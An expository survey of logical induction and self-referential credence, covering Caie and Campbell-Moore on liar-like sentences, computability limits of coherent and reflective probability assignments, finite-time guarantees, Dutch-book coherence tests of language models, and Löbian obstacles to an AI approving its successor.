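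Let λ be true exactly when your credence in it is below 0.5, and suppose you also have a credence in not-λ. If your credence in λ is below 0.5, λ is true and your penalty for it is more than 0.25. If your credence is exactly 0.5, λ is false and the penalty is 0.25. Being certain of not-λ then adds no penalty, so the best pair is 0.5 for λ and 1 for not-λ. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has twice the total penalty.

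The usual accuracy argument, which James Joyce put forward in 1998, points the other way. It holds that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. The pair 0.25 and 0.75 does this here:

| Credences in λ and not-λ | Penalty if λ is true | Penalty if λ is false | Penalty if you adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
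| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The pair in the last row has a lower penalty than Caie's pair in both middle columns. But if you adopt it, λ becomes true and your penalty rises to 1.125. Caie thinks only the last column matters, because you should judge credences by the world you would be in if you had them.

### Campbell-Moore's reply on accuracy

Caie's rule gives a strange result for a sentence, considered by Campbell-Moore, that is true exactly when your credence in it is at most 0.5. The rule recommends a credence of 0.5, which makes the sentence true. You would then be only 50% confident that your credence is at most 0.5, although it is. Caie had also argued for allowing incoherence because coherence conflicts with introspection, but his accuracy rule conflicts with introspection too.

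The rule can also recommend different credences in obviously equivalent sentences. For λ and "λ or 0 = 1", giving 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second yields the smallest total penalty. Campbell-Moore credits this observation to Benja Fallenstein. If credences may be below 0 or above 1, the rule sometimes recommends a negative one. For example, it recommends −0.25 for a sentence that is true exactly when your credence in it is strictly between −0.25 and 0.5.

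The recommended credences also depend on how one measures error. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when your credence in it is at most 0.5, or when that credence is at most 0.6 and your credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The sum of squared errors is smallest, at 0.2, when your credences are 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, while the sum of absolute errors is smallest, at 0.5, when they are 0.5 and 0. For ordinary sentences, a wide class of measures all support coherence.

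Campbell-Moore thinks these results make the traditional argument more tenable but don't prove it right. She turns to Konek and Levinstein for a positive reason to reject Caie's rule. They argue that credences are valuable because they fit the world, not because they change the world to fit them. On this view, you should judge credences by how accurate they are according to the credences you already have, not by what would happen if you adopted them.

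There are two ways to do this. The first is to weight each possible truth value by your present credence in it. If your credences in λ and not-λ are now 1/3 and 2/3, those same credences come out best, so you keep them. Campbell-Moore objects that this leaves out what you know about yourself. She imagines Sophie, who is certain both that a coin landed tails and that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences are coherent, so this method gives her no reason to change them.

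Campbell-Moore prefers to let an introspective person use her present credences to work out what is true. Since her credence of 1/3 in λ is below 0.5, λ is true, and the most accurate credences are 1 in λ and 0 in its negation. Once she adopts those, λ is false and the most accurate credences are reversed, so she has to keep switching forever. Campbell-Moore shows that these steps form a revision sequence, and that stable credences are possible again if probabilities can be ranges.

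The reply thus defends coherence at each step, but it leaves a reasoner with precise credences no stable credence to settle on. In contrast, a logical inductor's price settles close to the threshold, because its traders gradually reduce their orders as the price approaches it.

### Betting on a sentence that undermines itself

Caie's argument has a counterpart about betting. Suppose you will buy or sell a share of λ at a price equal to your credence in it. If your credence is 0.5 or more, λ is false, and a bookie can sell you a worthless share. If it is below 0.5, λ is true, and the bookie can buy a share from you, on which you will owe a dollar. Either way, you lose at least 50 cents.

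Campbell-Moore extends this result to every sentence she calls undermining, meaning one that would be false if you were certain of it and true if you gave it zero credence. A sentence that is true exactly when your credence in it is at least 1/2 is not undermining, because it would be true if you were certain of it.

One response is to make your guaranteed loss as small as possible. Campbell-Moore shows that this amounts to Caie's accuracy rule with distances instead of squared distances, so it has similar faults, and concludes instead that you should not bet at your credences in such a case. Philosophers have proposed other exceptions to betting at your credences, for example when the bookie knows more than you do, or when the size of the bet is correlated with the truth of the sentence.

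This is a good answer for a person, who can believe something and refuse to bet on it. A logical inductor cannot use it, because its credences are by definition the prices at which it trades, and it has its good properties because traders fail to exploit those prices. Logical induction has to restrict the bettor's orders instead.

The remaining traders can still rule out Caie's credences. If λ is priced at 0.5 and not-λ at 1, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.50 and pay out exactly $1, gaining 50 cents whichever sentence is true. With p = 0.5, an inductor's prices for χ_n and its negation therefore both approach 0.5, and its Brier penalty approaches 0.5, twice Caie's minimum.

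This ranking reverses against a bettor who sees the exact prices. If the bettor can trade at most one share of each sentence, they can take a dollar from someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 50 cents from someone with Caie's pair. Which credences lose less money therefore depends on how precisely bettors can observe them. Coherent credences lose nothing to bettors who cannot tell which side of the threshold a credence is on, whereas Caie's pair loses 50 cents even to them.

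### When a bet on the liar pays out

The exact model of Christiano and his co-authors gives the liar sentence λ the same probability, p. With p = 0.8, λ is false if P stands for the reasoner's actual credences, so anyone who sold a share of it for 80 cents would be right that it was overpriced. The seller would not need to watch which side of the threshold the price was on. But the axioms of Γ do not mention P, so Γ proves neither λ nor its negation. A market that pays out only on proofs would therefore leave the bet open forever, and the reasoner's credence would stay at 0.8.

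Γ settles χ_n, so a bet on it pays out and the inductor's uncertainty about each liar is temporary. The exact model's uncertainty is permanent, and it avoids losing to the bettor only because nobody can settle the bet. The bettor's success against logical induction is therefore not a reason to prefer the exact model.

The difficulty also affects only the reasoner whose credence the sentence mentions. A second program that waits for the inductor to set its price on day n can compare that price with 0.8 and consistently give χ_n a credence of 1 or 0. If other people or programs can read a system's credences exactly and bet against them, no price for that system's own liar sentences is safe, so neither approach can supply one. The system would need some way to decline the bet.

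## Whether a computable reasoner can meet the exact principles, even in the limit

No program can compute coherent credences over a theory that describes computation, even in the sense that a program can compute π, by printing as many digits as anyone requests. A weaker goal is for a program's credences to approach an exact model as it keeps running. A logical inductor does not achieve this, because its prices do not approach credences that satisfy the reflection principle.

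### Why no program computes coherent credences

Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment P, meaning that given any sentence and any margin of error, it would print a fraction within that margin of the sentence's credence. We could then use the program to build a complete theory, which contains every sentence of the language or its negation.

We list the sentences as φ_1, φ_2 and so on. P(φ_1) and P(not-φ_1) add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. We compute both with smaller and smaller margins of error until we can tell that one is positive, and add that sentence, which we call ψ_1, to the theory. P(ψ_1 and φ_2) and P(ψ_1 and not-φ_2) add up to P(ψ_1), which is positive, so we can choose between φ_2 and its negation in the same way. We continue through the whole list.

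Every finite part of this theory has positive probability, and a coherent assignment gives probability 0 to anything Γ refutes, so the theory is consistent with Γ. It also contains every theorem of Γ, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the program never chooses it. The program would therefore have produced a complete consistent extension of Γ, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Antoine Mercier, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Elijah Spiegel give this proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*.

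*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* has a shorter proof. For each φ, the program runs until its estimate of P(φ) excludes either 0 or 1. If the estimate excludes 0, the program outputs that Γ does not refute φ, and if it excludes 1, that Γ does not prove φ. No program can do this correctly for every sentence, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ that is true if and only if the program outputs that Γ does not prove δ. If the program does output that, Γ proves that this finite run occurs and therefore proves δ, so the output is wrong. If the program instead outputs that Γ does not refute δ, Γ refutes δ by the same reasoning, so that output is also wrong.

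The post also raises the possibility that a program could approach a reflective assignment from below, with estimates that never fall, and suggests that this may be easy to refute. It is indeed easy to refute. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not-φ), rising estimates for not-φ give falling estimates for φ. The program would then have bounds on both sides and could compute P(φ) to any precision.

Logical inductors avoid the difficulty by not being coherent on any day. Their limiting credences P_∞ are coherent, by Theorem 4.1.2 of Garrabrant and colleagues, so no program can compute them, although one can approach them.

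### What it costs to fix the ordinary whole numbers

Mercier and colleagues start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of induction. The first is that its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which they take to require at least the language of arithmetic. The second is that its probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam thought of such a logic as a design for a learning machine. They take this to require, ideally, that a program can compute the probabilities.

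In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a framework that adds empirical predicates to arithmetic. Its arithmetical symbols always refer to the ordinary whole numbers, so every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1. Therefore, no arithmetical formula can define the probabilities by picking out, for each sentence and each n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the sentence's probability. Such a formula would make it possible to define arithmetical truth as having probability 1, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

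Undefinability is a much stronger condition than uncomputability. No program could compute these probabilities, even with a halting oracle, a stronger oracle that decides whether programs using a halting oracle halt, or any oracle reached by repeating this step a finite number of times.

Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and proposed calling a probability function definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple, quantifier-free combinations of empirical statements, because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such statements contain no arithmetic except numerals, so the definable part leaves out the sentences that made the language rich.

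Mercier and colleagues show that it doesn't help to allow nonstandard numbers instead and keep only the Gaifman condition. Peano arithmetic settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, so coherence gives those claims the right probability, 0 or 1. If "n has property A" has the right probability for every n, the Gaifman condition ensures that "some number has property A" does too. Repeating this step for each further quantifier shows that every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every falsehood gets 0. Arithmetic therefore cannot define these probabilities either.

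Any coherent assignment over arithmetic that a program can compute, even only in the limit, must violate the Gaifman condition. This includes P_∞, a logical inductor's final beliefs. The exact model of Christiano and his co-authors also violates the condition, which looked like a drawback of its reflection, but this is no reason to prefer P_∞ to the exact model.

The remaining option is to require probability 1 only for what Peano arithmetic proves, which is ordinary coherence. Mercier and colleagues build such an assignment using a method from Solomon Feferman. The construction goes through the sentences in order, adding each one to the theory if it is consistent with Peano arithmetic and everything added so far, and adding its negation otherwise. A halting oracle can decide each consistency question, because a program that searches for a contradiction halts only if there is one. The assignment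 that gives probability 1 to the sentences in the finished theory and 0 to the rest is therefore coherent and limit-computable.

A reasoner with only these extreme credences could not learn anything by conditioning on evidence. Mercier and colleagues therefore average several such theories, each built from different assumptions about the empirical predicates. Evidence can change this average. It is still limit-computable, but by the proof above it cannot be made computable.

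They do not think limit-computable probabilities are accessible in Putnam's sense, because one never knows how far the current estimate is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. For finite beings, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They would like a computable function that in some sense "learns *logically*", and suggest giving weight to impossible worlds.

Logical induction, which they do not discuss, already does something like this, since its daily search for prices takes impossible worlds into account. Their impossibility proof concerns a single coherent assignment, so it does not cover an inductor, which produces a new, incoherent assignment each day, though their complaint does apply to P_∞.

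### Why P_∞ is certain only of theorems

Coherence alone does not determine the probability of a sentence that Γ neither proves nor refutes. Theorem 4.6.2 (Non-Dogmatism) of Garrabrant and colleagues adds a constraint for logical inductors:

- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1;
- if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0.

To see why the second part holds, suppose Γ does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader could start with a dollar, spend 50 cents on φ once a share costs less than 50 cents, spend another 25 cents once a share costs less than 25 cents, and so on. The trader buys at least one share each time and never risks more than the original dollar. Because Γ never rules out φ, the maximum possible value of the shares grows without limit. The definition of a logical inductor rules out such a trader because it counts possible winnings as well as secured ones.

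The theorem concerns only the limit. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor. How far P_∞(φ) must stay from 0 and 1 depends on how simple φ is. If Γ does not refute φ and the shortest program that prints φ is k bits long, then P_∞(φ) is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences.

The consistency of Γ is an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction from Γ has f(n) or fewer symbols. But if Γ is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so P_∞("Γ is consistent") is below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that nothing makes it even "particularly high". For each particular length, P_∞ assigns probability 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction is that short, yet it assigns some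 probability to the claim that a proof of a contradiction exists. They explain this by nonstandard numbers, since the theorems the inductor receives are never evidence against such numbers.

Some coherent assignments are less cautious. Feferman's method gives every unprovable sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and the 2013 model can be certain of every truth of arithmetic. An inductor's caution lets it condition on any sentence ψ that is consistent with Γ, and the resulting prices form a logical inductor for Γ with ψ added as an axiom.

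### Whether P_∞ is right about itself

To satisfy the reflection principle about itself, P_∞ must be certain that P_∞(φ) lies between a and b whenever P_∞(φ) is in that range. The inductor that Garrabrant described, which sets all prices to 0 if Peano arithmetic turns out to be inconsistent, does not meet this requirement. Its final credence in "0 = 0" is 1, so the principle requires it to be certain that this credence lies between 0.9 and 1.1. But Peano arithmetic proves that the credence lies in that range if and only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. P_∞ therefore gives both claims the same probability, which is below 1.

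Other inductors have no such instruction, but published theorems imply that none satisfies the principle. Let Γ be consistent, and let P_∞ be the limit of a computable logical inductor over Γ.

1. To state "a < P_∞(φ) < b" in arithmetic, say that there are fractions c and d, with a < c ≤ d < b, and a day N such that the price of φ lies between c and d, inclusive, on every day from N on. Since prices converge, this is true exactly when the limit lies strictly between a and b.

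2. Suppose Γ proved every true statement of this form. To find P_∞(φ) to within 0.01, a program could search for a proof of any such statement with b − a < 0.01. Some statement like this is true, so the search would end.

3. The statement it found might be false, because we have assumed only that Γ is consistent. Suppose the limit were below a or above b. Then some true statement would place it in a range that does not overlap the first, and Γ would prove that statement too. Γ would then prove that the price eventually stays in two ranges that do not overlap, which is a contradiction. So the limit is at worst exactly a or exactly b, and the answer is still accurate to within 0.01.

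4. The program would therefore compute P_∞. This is impossible, because P_∞ is coherent. So Γ fails to prove some true statement of this form, and by Non-Dogmatism P_∞ gives that statement a probability below 1, where the reflection principle demands exactly 1.

If Γ proves no falsehoods, the wording in the first step does not matter, because the argument works for any arithmetical formula that is true exactly when the limit lies between a and b.

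P_∞ assigns probability 1 to the correct price of every sentence on each particular day, because Γ can prove the result of each day's calculation. A claim about the limit, however, covers infinitely many days. Suppose such a claim is true but Γ cannot prove it, and let c, d and N be the values that make it true. For each particular day from N on, P_∞ assigns probability 1 to the price lying between c and d. But it also assigns some probability to the price leaving that range on some later day, which would have to be nonstandard. Nonstandard numbers thus cause P_∞'s error, although the 2013 reasoner needs them to be right about its liar sentence.

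Adding the missing statements to Γ as axioms would not solve the problem. A program can add only axioms it can list, and an inductor for the larger theory has its own prices and limit. The same argument applies to that limit.

The probability of a liar sentence about the limit is also less tightly constrained than in the exact model. Let λ be true if and only if P_∞(λ) < 0.8, and suppose Γ proves no falsehoods. If Γ proved λ, P_∞(λ) would be 1 and λ would be false. If Γ refuted λ, P_∞(λ) would be 0 and λ would be true. So Γ does neither, and Non-Dogmatism implies that P_∞(λ) is strictly between 0 and 1. The reflection principle would require exactly 0.8, but neither coherence nor Non-Dogmatism does.

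### Certainty without proof

Some limit-computable credences satisfy the principle. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives an example, the assignment D, using a method similar to Feferman's. D's program uses a halting oracle to complete a theory that describes a self-consistent assignment. For each sentence, it then looks for a narrow range in which the completed theory places the sentence's probability. This removes infinitesimals, so if the completed theory puts a probability infinitesimally above 0.5, D assigns 0.5.

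Unlike P_∞, D assigns probability 1 to some statements that Γ cannot prove. Because D is coherent, no program can compute it, so Γ cannot prove every true statement of the form "a < D(φ) < b". The reflection principle still requires D to assign probability 1 to all of these true statements.

If Γ proves no falsehoods, no coherent assignment definable in arithmetic satisfies both Non-Dogmatism and the reflection principle for its own definition. Choosing a different logical inductor cannot resolve this conflict. A program's guesses can converge to D, but they cannot form a logical inductor.

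Each policy is reasonable for the reasoner that has it. D's certainties about itself are true because of how D is defined. An inductor learns only from theorems, which cannot distinguish a true sentence that Γ cannot prove from a false one that Γ cannot refute, so it could not safely be certain of either without another source of information.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that there is a limit-computable reflective oracle, which puts it at the same level of computability as D. Such an oracle determines whether a program that can consult it gives a certain output with a probability above a given threshold. It avoids liar paradoxes by answering at random if the probability equals the threshold or if the program may fail to halt. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses these oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy,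 and this construction is also limit-computable. So a program can approach some exact models of self-knowledge, though it can never reach a coherent one.

### Asking only for the right average

Garrabrant asks whether an inductor's *expectation* of its final credences can match its present prices. Such a match is a weaker condition than the reflection principle. The argument above does not rule it out, because an uncertain reasoner's overestimates and underestimates may cancel, leaving its expectation correct.

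A commenter proposed that, if Peano arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, the inductor should add sentences one at a time instead of setting prices to 0, always choosing the first sentence that was logically consistent with what it had so far. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the prices converge whether or not Peano arithmetic is consistent. The commenter's proof also needed Peano arithmetic to show, for all but finitely many days, that the day's price is within a given margin of the limit.

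The commenter later marked that step as false. It could not work in general because P_∞ is uncomputable. If such proofs always existed, and Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, a program could compute P_∞ to any precision by searching for a proof and looking up the price on the day given in the proof.

In a second comment, the same person argued that assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent should not change the price the inductor expects on any later day it can compute. If so, the inductor's uncertainty about consistency affects its expectations about the limiting price but not about the prices on those days.

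### Final beliefs that a trader could exploit

P_∞ also fails the test that defines a logical inductor when used as a fixed price list from the first day. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves this for any price list that never changes. Consider an infinite string of 0s and 1s that Γ leaves open. There are 2ᵐ possible statements of what its first m digits are, and exactly one is true. Their prices add up to a dollar, so at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

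Each day, a trader sells what it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next statement in the list. Prices never change, so it gets its dollar back and can never lose more than a dollar. When m is 20, at least one statement costs a millionth of a dollar or less, and the trader holds at least a million shares of it for a day. Its possible winnings therefore have no upper limit as m grows.

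The trader gets rich only if no program can print the string. If a program could print it, a stronger version of Non-Dogmatism would keep the prices of all its prefixes above some fixed positive number. According to the post, the criterion may therefore be too strong, because it constrains how prices approach the limit as well as the limit itself.

A defender of logical induction therefore has to judge the daily prices by how they change. Coherent final beliefs are not enough to pass the test, and D would fail it in the same way if it were held fixed from the start.

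The post considers two ways to relax the criterion. One would ignore winnings that occur only in a set of possible worlds with probability zero. The other would count a trader as successful only if its wealth tended to infinity, which would exclude the earlier trader because it is usually a dollar down in the world where it occasionally has a fortune. A commenter sketched a trader that would defeat any fixed price list even under this second version. It looks for a sequence of ever longer conjunctions in which the nth costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on each. It never spends more than a dollar in total, and if all the conjunctions are true, each purchase yields shares worth at least a dollar.

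## Whether guarantees that hold only eventually can be used in design

At some point a designer has to stop an AI system's reasoning and act on its answer. The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, where a day is one round of the algorithm and may take any amount of real time. Critics can therefore object that the theorems imply nothing about the day the designer stops.

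### A billion bad days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the main premise of this objection themselves. By their Theorem 4.6.1 (Closure under Finite Perturbations), if two sequences of price lists differ on only finitely many days and one is a logical inductor, the other is too.

To see why, suppose a trader could exploit the altered sequence. We could write the altered prices into its program as constants, so that it makes the same trades against the original sequence. The price differences on the altered days would change its total profit by only a fixed amount, so its profits would still be unlimited. The modified trader would therefore exploit the original sequence too.

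We can take a working inductor and replace its first billion price lists with ones that give 0.99 to every sentence, including contradictions. The result is still a logical inductor, so every theorem about logical inductors applies to it. In the introspection theorem, for example, the errors ε_n only have to shrink to zero eventually. If we set ε_n to 2 for the first billion days, the theorem's inequalities hold on those days whatever the prices are.

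The theorems also cover efficiently computable sequences of sentences, but a designer often has a single question, such as whether a particular program will ever delete a particular file. The designer can put the sentence expressing that question in a sequence, but the theorem allows errors on any finite number of the sequence's members. The designer can also ask the same question every day. If Γ proves the sentence, its price will tend to 1, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this will take.

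A logical inductor can take time to learn even simple logical relations. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an inductor on day 17 assigns probability 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ alone. Dividing the first by the second would make the probability of φ given ψ equal to 12, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1.

Theorem 4.6.1 is about the criterion. A designer would run a particular algorithm and would not deliberately build in a billion bad days, but the algorithm in *Logical Induction* allows the same problem. Its list of traders can be in any order, with repeats, and the nth trader starts trading on day n. Someone could put a billion traders that never trade at the top of the list. The combined trader would then make no trades for a billion days, every price list would pass the daily test, and the algorithm would output whichever list it tried first. A guarantee about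 a given day therefore has to come from details that the criterion leaves open.

### Why no program can compute the waiting time

A designer who relies on such a guarantee has no general way to calculate how long to wait. If the background theory Γ proves φ, the price of φ eventually stays above 0.99. But Proposition 5.5.1 of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that if Γ can describe computations, no logical inductor has a computable function that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and gives a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, provided that φ is a theorem.

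Suppose there were one. Given any sentence φ, we could run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ from Γ.
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n, later than f(φ, 1/b), on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If Γ proves φ, the first search succeeds and f's guarantee prevents the second from succeeding. If Γ does not prove φ, the first search never ends, but Non-Dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches in parallel would therefore decide whether Γ proves any given sentence, which no program can do.

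This proof does not settle how fast the errors in the introspection theorem shrink, because it depends on the fact that no program can separate theorems from other sentences. A program can settle any claim about the inductor's price on a given day by running the inductor. A particular algorithm might therefore have a computable rate for its introspection errors, although Theorem 4.6.1 rules out a single rate for all inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time relates to speed of convergence. A later research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), still described the theory as lacking estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need.

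One limit on mistakes does follow from their existence proof. The algorithm gives the kth trader on the list, with a budget of b dollars, a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the combined trader. The combined trader never gains more than a dollar, and the budgets ensure that the other traders' weighted losses never exceed two dollars. The kth trader's weighted gain is therefore at most three dollars, so

total gain of trader k ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

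If the hundredth trader has a budget of one dollar and gains at least ten cents each time it bets against a certain kind of mistake, it can do so at most about 8 × 10³¹ times. This bound does not determine when the mistakes occur, and it excludes any that occur while the trader is waiting for earlier bets to pay out.

This number depends heavily on the weights. If we replace the factor 2⁻ᵏ with 1/(k(k + 1)), the proof still works, and the limit for the same trader falls to about 600,000 mistakes. Some of the very large figures therefore come from choices that keep the proof simple, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that they preferred clarity to efficiency. Better weights solve only part of the problem, because a list of all efficient programs will put most useful traders far past hundredth place.

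### What a day costs

The daily search for prices is also extremely slow, because it tests price lists one at a time against every true/false labelling of the sentences. With 30 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁶⁰ price lists and a billion labellings, and the algorithm soon needs finer prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and the algorithm itself "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no overall figure for the running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

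A user also cannot direct the algorithm at one question, for example by telling it to concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that allocates computing time, queries a partly trained inductor about which facts are related, and sometimes trains the inductor further. They call these ideas purely speculative.

### Using the theory as a guide

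Garrabrant and colleagues' main reply is that nobody should expect to run a logical inductor. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can do this, but the basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning, where such "ensemble methods" often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will lead to practical methods in the same way. They also think reliable systems will be easier to build if engineers can relate their approximations to an ideal algorithm with proven properties.

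The comparison is a good reason to study logical induction, but it also supports much of the objection. People trust a practical ensemble method because it does well on test data, and Solomonoff's theorems do not guarantee its performance. Similarly, the self-trust theorem does not cover a program that borrows ideas from logical induction but takes shortcuts, so someone has to test the program itself.

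A more direct reply is to use fewer traders. The construction works with any list of traders, such as those that run in linear time, although the resulting market has fewer of the desirable properties. The proofs build traders that profit from particular mistakes, so a designer who needed only a few properties could include the traders for those and leave out most others. The useful traders would then be near the top of the list, where the limit on mistakes is smallest. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a limited domain and some very fast traders, then finding approximately stable prices with gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. Nobody had tested this when they wrote.

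Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, design a related agent whose running time they can state. The agent faces a sequence of choices. For each one, every hypothesis in a collection recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent then holds an auction and takes the option recommended by the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and collects the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more money than it has, so one that repeatedly promises more than it earns runs out. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that the agent will eventually test it again.

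If every hypothesis runs in time of order g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time of order g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no agent that meets their criterion can run in time of order g(t). The agent therefore needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, and this extra time is almost as small as it could be.

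The agent is still guaranteed to behave well only eventually. If it cannot predict distant binary digits of π, it must learn to bet on them at even odds, but may bet badly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation on any given problem "cannot exist".

The construction does give some figures for finite times. The total amount by which the agent overestimates its rewards cannot exceed the total allowance it has handed out. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so after a thousand rounds the agent's estimates are too high by at most about 0.012 on average. But with such small allowances, the tenth hypothesis cannot bid 0.5 until about round 3 × 10²¹, unless it has earned money by winning earlier auctions.

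Larger allowances speed this up. If hypothesis i receives 1/(√n × i²), the tenth hypothesis can make the same bid after about 660 rounds, but the upper bound on average overestimation after a thousand rounds rises to about 0.10. A designer can therefore calculate in advance how much accuracy to give up for faster testing. This is closer to an engineering guarantee than the theorems about logical inductors, though it covers estimates of reward and not beliefs in general. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also imply coherence like that of a logical inductor, and whether their theory can help people build better real systems.

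### What the exact models offer at a finite time

The exact model of Christiano and his co-authors has no early period in which its guarantees might fail, but a designer could at best run a program whose probability estimates approach such a model.

The eventual guarantees of logical induction may be weak, but they are stronger than those of a program that merely converges to an exact model. For example, a program's guesses at the limit-computable assignment D eventually come close to the right numbers, but the construction places no useful condition on the guesses at any finite stage. By contrast, for any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the shortest proofs are far too long to find by then.

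Exact methods can still be better for small problems. If all of a designer's questions concern programs fast enough for a resource-limited reflective oracle, the oracle gives accurate answers from the start, so the designer doesn't need a guarantee that holds only eventually.

### Betting against language models

A designer who cannot prove that today's credences are good can still test them for coherence. Given a finite set of questions with known logical relations, linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the combination of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. The profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this profit to evaluate language models and as a training penalty. It notes that logical induction rests on the same principle, although logical induction concerns logical statements and the paper's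 proposal concerns ordinary events.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the test to 15 models. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold.

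Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, draws on logical induction more directly and aims to use its bounded traders "at finite, learnable scale". These traders can bet on only a few related statements at a time. The restriction matters because checking a whole set of credences for coherence is NP-complete, which means it has no known polynomial-time method, whereas checking all groups up to a fixed size takes only polynomial time.

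The first experiment tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When all the related questions came in the same format, the models were nearly coherent, with median profits between 0 and 0.024 per unit staked. This was below the threshold of 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. Profits were larger when the same question was asked in two formats, as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. Betting on the difference earned an average of between 0.02 and 0.15.

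Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the best trader's profit. In about half the runs, the model became coherent in a useless way, either by giving every statement 0.5 or by becoming certain of things that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. A second version added a penalty for inaccurate credences in statements whose truth was known. Its results, averaged over ten runs, were much better:

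| | Ordinary training | Accuracy penalty only | Accuracy penalty and traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from a statement and its negation | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit from two formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with the traders and 83% with ordinary training. The method carried over only partly to a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four lost much of its accuracy on facts.

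This is close to the experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested, with a limited domain, simple traders and gradient descent. It is good evidence that a small set of traders can make a real model more coherent within a known amount of training. It is much weaker evidence that the model's beliefs are reasonable because, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model was already nearly coherent within a single format, but it was also almost completely certain of most of its answers.

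Both experiments test coherence between statements about the world, so neither tests self-knowledge or self-trust. A test of self-knowledge would be easy to add. One could ask a model for its credence in a statement, then ask in a separate session how likely it is that this credence is above 70%. The first answer would immediately settle the second question.

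## Choosing actions, approving successors and predicting other reasoners

An agent that has to act on its beliefs, as well as report them, faces problems in reasoning about itself that testing its answers would not reveal. It may have to decide whether to hand control to a later version of itself, evaluate actions it is sure it won't take, or predict another agent that is predicting it.

### Approving a successor

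Suppose a program controls the gate of a reservoir. It reasons in a theory T, which consists of Peano arithmetic and a description of the reservoir. It raises the gate to a given height only if T proves that this height will not cause a flood. Its designers offer it a faster successor with the same theory and rule. The program will hand over control only if T proves that the successor never causes a flood.

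This can be difficult even though the successor acts only on proofs. Suppose T proves that ten metres causes a flood. Unless the program works through the successor's search itself, it has to show that T contains no proof that ten metres is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T proved that no such proof exists, it would also prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent theory of this kind.

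The program could instead try to rely on T's proofs in general. For each height, it would then need T to prove the statement "if T proves that this height is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that the height is safe. So the program can trust its successor only about heights that it can already prove safe in T.

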